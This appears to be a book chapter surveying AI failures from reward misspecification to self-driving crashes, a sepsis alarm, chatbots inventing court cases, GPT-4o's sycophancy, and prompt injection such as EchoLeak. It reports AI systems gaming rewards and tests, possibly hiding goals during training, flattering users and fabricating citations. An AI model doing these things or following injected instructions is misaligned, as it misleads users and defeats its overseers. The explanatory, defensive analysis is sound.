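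They also showed a language model called Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown numbers before doing a sum. When they gave it a sum without unknowns, it still asked a needless question, such as "What's 6?" "Goal" may not be the right word here, since Gopher may only have copied the pattern of the examples. Geirhos's example of the stars and moons has the same structure. The distinctive danger with agents is that they may remain competent while working towards the wrong thing.

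Shah and colleagues worry about a more advanced version of the problem. A system with an undesired goal might understand that its designers would penalise it for showing that goal, and so behave well throughout training. The designers could not then distinguish it from a system with the right goal, even with a correct reward. This is only a possibility, and Shah and colleagues asked for research on how likely goal misgeneralisation is in practice.

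### Whether more capable agents exploit wrong rewards more

Krakovna and colleagues had argued that a better learning algorithm can find loopholes that a worse one would miss, so correct rewards become more important as AI improves. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this idea in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulations, and measured the results with a second reward that represented what the designers wanted. In their main test, they increased the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

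| Simulation | Flawed rewards tested | True reward fell | Fall came with a sudden change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Covid restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, a video game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car that had to join a busy motorway. The designers wanted to keep average journey times short, but they rewarded the agent for the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. For example, with twenty cars on the motorway and one waiting to join, the average speed is 50 km/h if the car joins and everyone then drives at 50. If it stays stopped and the others drive at 60, the average is about 57 km/h, but the waiting car never completes its journey.

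Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes *phase transitions*. Tests on small systems may give no sign that larger ones will behave differently. Comparing the flawed reward with the true one on ordinary behaviour may not help either. In most of the simulations, the two usually rose and fell together, but some agents still found ways to raise the flawed reward while lowering the true one.

Training time mattered as a measure of capability, along with network size. In Riverraid, for example, larger networks did no harm, but long training on one of the flawed rewards eventually lowered the true reward.

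The researchers chose the flaws in the rewards, so five failures out of nine doesn't show how often flawed rewards cause trouble. Two of the five also depend on a debatable idea of what people want. In the Covid simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. This counted as a failure because early restrictions might be unpopular. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. This counted as a failure because the true reward was the cost of treatment, but many patients would prefer the lower risk. The traffic cases are more convincing because a car that never joins the road is clearly not what people want.

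### How far to push a proxy

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a similar effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model to measure true quality because it was cheaper than human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked how the large model scored the results.

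One way to optimise is to have the language model write n answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. A larger n pushes the proxy harder. Gao and colleagues measured the resulting distance d from the original model's behaviour, where

d² = log n − (n − 1)/n,

and found that the gain in true quality closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α describes how much the proxy helps at first, and β how quickly its errors take over. True quality rises until d reaches α/2β and then falls, even though the proxy's own score keeps rising. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the formula gives these results:

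| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

This happens because a high proxy score can come from either a good answer or an error in the proxy. The top-scoring answer among 16 is probably just good, but 60,000 answers are likely to include a few with proxy scores that are far too high, and choosing the highest score favors those. Reinforcement learning also produced a rise and then a fall, with a slightly different formula.

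Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more judgements, could be optimised further before quality fell. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the proxy more, which differs from Pan's results in traffic. The study is limited because its judge was a large reward model, which could overlook flaws that the proxies also overlook but people would notice.

Both studies used systems much weaker than those of 2026. Later results conflict on whether more capable models game their tests more. Rogero cites two comparisons of coding models in which more capable models generally did so more, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third in which they did so less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that it raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 per cent. Letting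 models reason for longer had only a weak effect. The training probably raised the rate partly by making models more capable, because some of the earlier models were too weak to get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

### Whether these are ordinary bugs

A sceptic could say that all these cases are ordinary programming errors. Someone measured a block from the wrong point or forgot to fence off a play area, and the program ran as written. The fixes partly support this view, since a few white lines solved the grasping problem and a penalty dealt with the endless running, without any new theory of AI.

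But an ordinary bug appears only when a user happens to trigger it, whereas training searches for any behaviour that scores well. A loophole that a person would come across once in a million games can become an agent's normal way of playing. Better training makes the search more thorough, so a reward that worked for a weak agent may fail for a strong one, as in Pan's traffic simulation.

There is also a mathematical reason why careful programming may not be enough. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls a proxy *hackable* if some change of policy would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Suppose an office robot should clean both the kitchen and the hall, but its proxy counts only the kitchen. If it always cleans the hall and cleans the kitchen half the time, it cleans 1.5 rooms on average and scores 0.5 on the proxy. Switching to a policy that cleans the kitchen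 60 per cent of the time and never cleans the hall raises the score to 0.6 but lowers the average number of rooms cleaned to 0.6.

The paper proves that if every random mixture of actions is allowed, this conflict exists for any proxy except one that gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies as the true reward does. The conflict can disappear if the robot has fewer options. If it can only do nothing, clean the kitchen or clean both rooms, the proxy never ranks a worse option above a better one. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the conflict, and in four of Pan's nine cases larger networks did no harm.

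Programmers can fix a bug only after they notice it, and the score doesn't reveal the bug in these cases. Clark and Amodei could watch the boat going in circles, but nobody can watch everything a large system does. Pan and colleagues tried to automate the monitoring with programs that compared an agent's actions with a trusted agent's and flagged suspicious differences. Every program they tried scored below 0.6 on at least one of the five tasks, on the same scale as the pneumonia detectors, where guessing gets 0.5.

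## 2016–2026: cars and a hospital alarm outside their tested conditions

The programs that Pan and colleagues built to monitor agents often missed agents that had gone wrong. The companies that first put automated driving on public roads had the person in the driver's seat monitor the software. In fatal crashes in Florida in 2016 and Arizona in 2018, the software failed to recognise what was crossing in front of the car, and the person had stopped paying attention.

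### A lorry across a Florida highway

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown was travelling near Williston, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed, but it was a driver-assistance system, so Brown still had to watch the road. An oncoming lorry turned left across his path, and the car drove into the side of its trailer. According to *Investigation PE 16-007*, Habib's report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, the car's emergency braking system gave no warning and did not brake, and Brown took no action either.

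Tesla said at the time that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. The system also had a more basic limit. Tesla had built the emergency braking mainly to prevent rear-end collisions, and it could not reliably handle traffic crossing from the side.

The trade magazine EHS Today (2017) reported that Brown had set the speed at 74 mph and had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he spent on Autopilot. The car detected his hands by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel, so it may have missed a light touch. Tesla used turning force as a proxy for attention, but it was a poor one because a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road.

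The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of accidents and leaves legal blame to the courts. Its full report on the crash, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with Brown's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. Goldin (2017) reports in *NTSB Cites Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* that the board also criticised a design that let drivers disengage for long periods. According to Good Morning America, the board's chairman told reporters that Tesla had let Brown use the system "outside of the environment for which it was designed".

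The 2016 timeline lists this as a fatal accident of a self-driving car, which overstates what Autopilot could do. The failure was partly that the software could not recognise a crossing lorry and partly that people were allowed to use it on roads where lorries cross.

### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

Uber's test cars were meant to drive themselves along mapped routes, with an employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records.

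The car detected objects with radar, cameras and *lidar*, which measures distance with laser light. Its program labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with that label. But the program discarded the earlier positions whenever the label changed. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary.

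| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
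| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

A single position doesn't show which way someone is going. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, a person covers almost 6 metres between the first of these rows and the one at 1.5 seconds. That is enough to show that she is crossing the road, but the program kept starting again from one position. When a label lasted a little longer, the program predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

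The system never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety drivers said they routinely met such people, and Uber's training included them. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so more miles on the same road would not necessarily have exposed the problem.

### Why the car did not brake

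About 1.5 seconds before impact, the program planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds it no longer could, and it detected an emergency. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over, because a false alarm could make it brake violently and needlessly. The car did not warn the driver during that second. After the delay, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could not prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually.

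Even without the delay, the program's braking limits would have prevented the car from stopping in time. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when it recognised the emergency. Stopping from 43 mph in that distance requires an average deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared. The program allowed at most 7, although the police estimated that the car could manage about 9 on that road. The program also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed, so reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds.

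By a rough calculation, if the car had braked at once within both limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. If braking force had also built up at the faster rate Uber adopted after the crash, 20 metres per second cubed, the speed would have been about 23 mph. Removing the one-second delay would therefore have helped little without faster braking, and the best remedy was to predict her path earlier.

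The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on, varying Herzberg's movements in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, slightly slower than the real car was going.

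### The person who was supposed to watch

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. An inward-facing camera recorded her looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up one second before it, and began to steer too late to avoid it.

In video from the car, Herzberg seems to appear out of darkness only two seconds before impact. The NTSB found that the camera made the road look much darker than it was. In a later test, a police officer driving slowly towards the scene could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet away. He was expecting to see her, but the board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

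The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of its drivers, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing factors. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It could check on drivers by reviewing video but rarely did, and investigators found no sign that it had ever reviewed this driver's. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and people tend to stop paying attention when they monitor a machine that nearly always works. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

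Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It also removed the braking delay, left Volvo's system on and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

### A pull-over with a person under the car

Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors (GM), ran robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The robotaxi hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

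Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent found no broken sensors or computers. The car had correctly tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan before they collided, but it had not predicted that she would end up in its lane.

The program's response to a collision depended partly on where the impact was. It would make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but pull over to get out of traffic after a side impact. It worked out the location from what it had been tracking just before contact. By then the pedestrian was lying close in front of the car, and the lidar sensors it relied on detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The program therefore classified the collision as a side impact and pulled over.

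The car was already in the outermost lane, which should have been enough for it to stop there. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the program kept looking for a place to stop. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the program classified as a mechanical fault. A camera on the left side had shown the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time.

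Cruise's program got the pedestrian's position wrong. The changing labels, which caused the wrong prediction in Tempe, made no difference here because the program treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person when it responded to a collision. Pulling over after a minor knock is a sensible rule, but it is safe only if the program has confirmed that nobody is under the car. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

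Exponent also thought that the first impact might have been unavoidable even if the robotaxi had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own timings. The robotaxi was travelling at 17.6 mph when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the limit in Uber's car, would have stopped it in just over a second. Instead it sped up to 19.1 mph and began to brake only a quarter of a second before hitting her. Exponent may have allowed for a long delay in recognising the danger.

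Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software. According to NHTSA, the company said the new software would have kept the car stationary after the collision.

### What Cruise told people

News reports at first blamed the robotaxi for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. To correct this, Cruise's managers showed journalists a video that ended before their own car hit the woman. They apparently did not yet know that the car had dragged her. By the next morning they and more than 100 employees knew, but the company did not tell the journalists or correct its account.

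Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff meant to inform regulators by playing them a full 45-second video, without pointing out the dragging. In three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash, but disclosed it in a report the following month.

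Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead them. The firm had not interviewed the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions.

The later legal settlements undercut that finding. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete reporting (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). In November it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that many of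 Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company cut 24 per cent of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

### Towed trucks, school buses and a flooded road

Other companies kept expanding, and their recalls record further conditions that their software could not handle. A recall of this kind normally means a software update, and the cars do not have to go back to a factory. These are some of the main ones from 2023 to 2025, including Cruise's:

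| Company and date | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023 | 950 | Pulled over after a collision when they should have stayed still |
| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged the path of a towed vehicle |
| Waymo, June 2024 | 672 | Could hit poles beside the road |
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Could hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed school buses that had stopped for children |
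| Zoox, December 2025 | 332 | Crossed the centre of the road near junctions |

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, issued the February 2024 recall after two crashes in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into another lane. A Waymo car predicted the pickup's path wrongly and hit it, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Two human drivers might well have reacted differently from each other, but every car in a fleet runs the same program, so a mistake that one car makes in an unusual situation is likely to recur when another car is in the same situation.

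Software updates do not always fix a problem the first time. After Waymo said it had updated its software to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more cases.

The AI Incident Database's *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists more such cases. In January 2026 a Waymo car drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, and its passenger got out. In March another reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. In April one reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a waterway. Other Waymo cars reportedly entered closed motorway construction zones in Arizona and California that month.

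In the flooding and construction cases, the road existed but was unsafe or closed at the time, so a map made in advance was not enough to determine whether a car should use it. Human drivers also misjudge floods, and a list of incidents is not enough to determine whether they do so more often than self-driving cars. Atherton warns that clusters in the database partly reflect what its editors chose to research.

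### Crash rates per mile

Researchers compare robotaxis with human drivers by crashes per distance driven. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The second figure has a wide margin of error because serious crashes are rare.

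The researchers work for Waymo, but they published in a peer-reviewed journal and used crash reports that the company has to file with regulators, which limits how far they could skew the results in its favor. They still had to make choices when estimating the crash rate for human drivers, such as how to allow for the many minor crashes that people never report.

An insurance study avoids some of these problems. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) counted liability claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, against 78 and 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. The insurer Swiss Re, which worked on the study, has its own reasons to get such numbers right, but Waymo staff co-wrote this study too.

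Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), of the University of Central Florida, had no such tie. They compared the conditions of about 2,100 crashes involving automated vehicles with those of about 35,000 involving human-driven vehicles. The automated vehicles did better in most situations but worse at dawn and dusk and when turning. The study doesn't give crashes per mile, and it mixed robotaxis with driver-assistance systems like Tesla's, so it is weak evidence about Waymo in particular. It is useful mainly as a warning that a system can do well on average and still do badly in some conditions.

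Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. If drivers cause r deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is about e^(−rn). *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of seeing no deaths falls to 5 per cent after 275 million miles, which is far more than either Waymo study covered.

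The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers is still strong, because the differences are large and appear in two kinds of data. But crash rates leave out much of what went wrong in the cases above, such as a car blocking an ambulance or passing a stopped school bus. A low crash rate also doesn't rule out a terrible response to a rare event. The October collision was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles.

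### A sepsis alarm that missed two-thirds of cases

A 2021 test of a hospital alarm shows how much an outside check can change the assessment of how well a system works. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records to American hospitals, sold a program that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from data in the record. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although Epic had published little about how well it worked.

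Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within the range that Epic recommended. The table follows from their published totals:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
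| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The program caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a *sensitivity* of 33 per cent. It raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. If staff had rechecked patients at every alert to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would have had to examine 109 patients for each one they found.

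Even the correct alerts often added nothing, because doctors had already acted. Only 183 of the correctly flagged patients, about one in 38 of all patients flagged, had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as the pneumonia detectors, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. Some of the gap may exist because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals assign for payment, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The program may therefore have been less accurate in Michigan than where Epic developed it, or it may never have predicted sepsis as well as Epic's scores suggested.

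Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and ignored the tuning that a hospital should do before using the program. A hospital can choose its own threshold, and a higher one would produce fewer alerts but miss more patients. The 0.63 does not depend on the threshold, so only a change to the model or its data could improve it.

In 2022 Epic changed its sepsis prediction program, as Casey Ross reported for the health news site STAT. The company advised hospitals to train the program on their own patients before using it, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the program rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. These orders predict sepsis well only because a doctor already suspects an infection, so relying on them is a shortcut.

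In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, also at Michigan, measured how much the original program depended on such clues. When they used its scores from the whole hospital stay, it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87 per cent of the time. This fell to 62 per cent when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. With only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, it was 53 per cent, barely better than guessing. The records dated from 2018 to 2020, so these figures describe the program before Epic changed it.

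## 2022–2026: chatbots and software assistants in everyday use

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Unlike the cars and the sepsis alarm, which each did one job, the chatbot would attempt almost anything people typed. Within three years, companies had connected similar programs to their email and live databases. Wrong objectives, unfamiliar conditions and attacks still caused failures, but the amount of damage often depended on whether somebody checked the program's output or limited what it could access.

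### Six court decisions that never existed

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer at the firm representing Mata, wanted earlier cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, but the firm's research service gave him little access to federal decisions. He used ChatGPT instead, thinking it was a kind of search engine.

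In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel reviewed the prompts that Schwartz, a lawyer for the plaintiff, had given ChatGPT. Schwartz first asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline for filing a lawsuit, and it did so without citing any cases. He then typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT responded with cases. Six of the decisions he used did not exist.

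The invented decisions looked convincing at a glance. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* named real judges and had a citation in the proper form, but the citation pointed to a page in one unrelated decision, and the case number belonged to another. The text began as a claim over one man's death and became a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Another invented decision cited itself as a precedent.

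A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large amount of text. From thousands of legal documents, it learns that a citation has two names, a volume, a page, a court and a year. It learns much less about any particular case, which may appear in the training text once or never. When the model writes a citation, each piece only has to fit the pieces before it, so a false citation in the right format can be a very likely continuation. A request for cases makes a false citation more likely, because in text such requests are usually followed by a list of cases and seldom by an admission that there are none.

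Companies train chatbots further to make them helpful and accurate, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that their tests often reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8, and the model would do better to admit that it didn't know. A penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. A three-point penalty sets that threshold at 75 per cent.

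The invented cases therefore result mainly from a wrong objective, since both stages of training can reward a plausible answer over an admission of not knowing. The lawyers should have caught them. Schwartz did ask ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case existed and that he could find it in two legal databases. But ChatGPT produced this reply the same way it had produced the case, by predicting text.

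Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for legal research, but he objected to the lawyers' failure to check the cases, and still more to their conduct afterwards. Avianca's lawyers reported in March 2023 that they could not find most of the cases, and in April the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered copies. Schwartz had failed to find the full text of *Varghese*, yet he prepared excerpts from ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and submitted them. They did not admit where the cases came from until 25 May. Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty, for which their firm was jointly liable. He also required them to write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion.

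Cases like the one Castel called unprecedented soon became common. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which courts dealt with material invented by AI. It had more than 700 by December 2025, about nine-tenths of them from that year, and he was adding a few a day. If that pace continued, the total passed 1,000 early in 2026. Many of the filings came from people without lawyers. Such filings are still rare among the tens of millions of cases that American courts alone receive each year, but the database includes only inventions that somebody noticed and a court wrote about.

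### The airline that disowned its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within a week and spent months asking for a partial refund. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

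In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for inaccurate information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, who decided the claim, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the company was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, which included 650.88 in damages as well as interest and fees.

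The ruling does not support the common claim that a language model invented the policy. Rivers noted that Air Canada had provided no information about what kind of chatbot it was. Moffatt used it nearly three weeks before ChatGPT's release, when many companies' chatbots still chose from answers written by staff. An employee may have typed the rule wrongly or failed to update it. The evidence supports only one part of the explanation, a missing safeguard, because comparing the chatbot's answer with the linked page would have exposed the mistake whatever its source.

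The tribunal's decisions don't bind courts, and the sum was small. But the principle gives companies a reason to check their chatbots' answers instead of leaving that to customers.

### An update that pleased its users

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and agreed with nearly everything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

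Researchers call this tendency to please *sycophancy*. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers with several reward signals and adjusting it to raise the combined score. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The idea was reasonable, because a thumbs-up often means that an answer was helpful, but it led to sycophancy because people also like to be told they are right.

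In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. An honest criticism scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while flattery scores 0.6 for quality and 0.95 for approval. The result depends on how much weight approval gets:

| Weight on approval | Combined score, honest answer | Combined score, flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
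| 60% | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Above 40 per cent, training favours flattery even though the quality signal still scores criticism higher. OpenAI similarly thought that its new signal had weakened the influence of its main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. But the company had also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data, and it thought the changes together might have caused the problem. It did not publish an experiment that separated their effects.

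Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check because it relied on much the same proxy as the new reward, so a flattering model would do well on both if users enjoy flattery.

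OpenAI could have anticipated this. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had found that both people and reward models trained on human choices sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one.

Users' approval is good evidence about a chatbot's tone. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people asked for the old model back, partly because they missed its warmth, and the company restored it for paying users. But approval is weak evidence about whether a business plan will work, because people rate the reply long before they find out. The sycophancy failure is a clear case of a wrong objective, and OpenAI responded to it by promising to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics looked good.

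### Instructions hidden in the material

The people who provoked Tay talked to it directly. When an assistant reads email and web pages, an attacker can reach it indirectly through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in text that someone else asks the assistant to read.

A language model receives all its input as one sequence. If a user asks for a summary of today's email, the sequence contains the developer's instructions, the request and the messages themselves. The sender of one message might have included a request for a copy of the user's calendar. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give priority to the developer and the user. But the model processes the markers and the messages together, so this priority is only a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that defeats it.

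Databases once had a similar weakness, because attackers could type commands into web forms meant for names and addresses. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database determines what the command does before handling the data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no such boundary between commands and data, and that there may never be a complete fix. Telling a model to ignore all instructions in the material it reads would not be enough, even if it always obeyed, because users often want it to act on them, for example when a colleague's email contains the steps for booking a room.

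EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, was a weakness of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's email and documents. An outsider could send an employee a message with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that message along with confidential material, follow the instructions and send some of the material to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft had a filter to catch such messages, but the researchers got past it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that no customers had been affected.

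This failure is an attack by definition, but the possible damage depended on what Copilot could do. It could read an outsider's text, see confidential files and send information out, all without anyone's approval. In October 2025 Meta recommended that an unsupervised agent have at most two of these three abilities. Meta grouped the ability to change things with the ability to send information. Under this recommendation, an assistant that reads untrusted email and private files would need a person's approval before sending anything.

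*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version called CaMeL, built by Google researchers and others. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't take any actions. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks it from going where the rules forbid. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test with this protection guaranteed, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. The guarantee covers only what the rules forbid, so someone still has to write good rules, and hidden text can still make a summary wrong.

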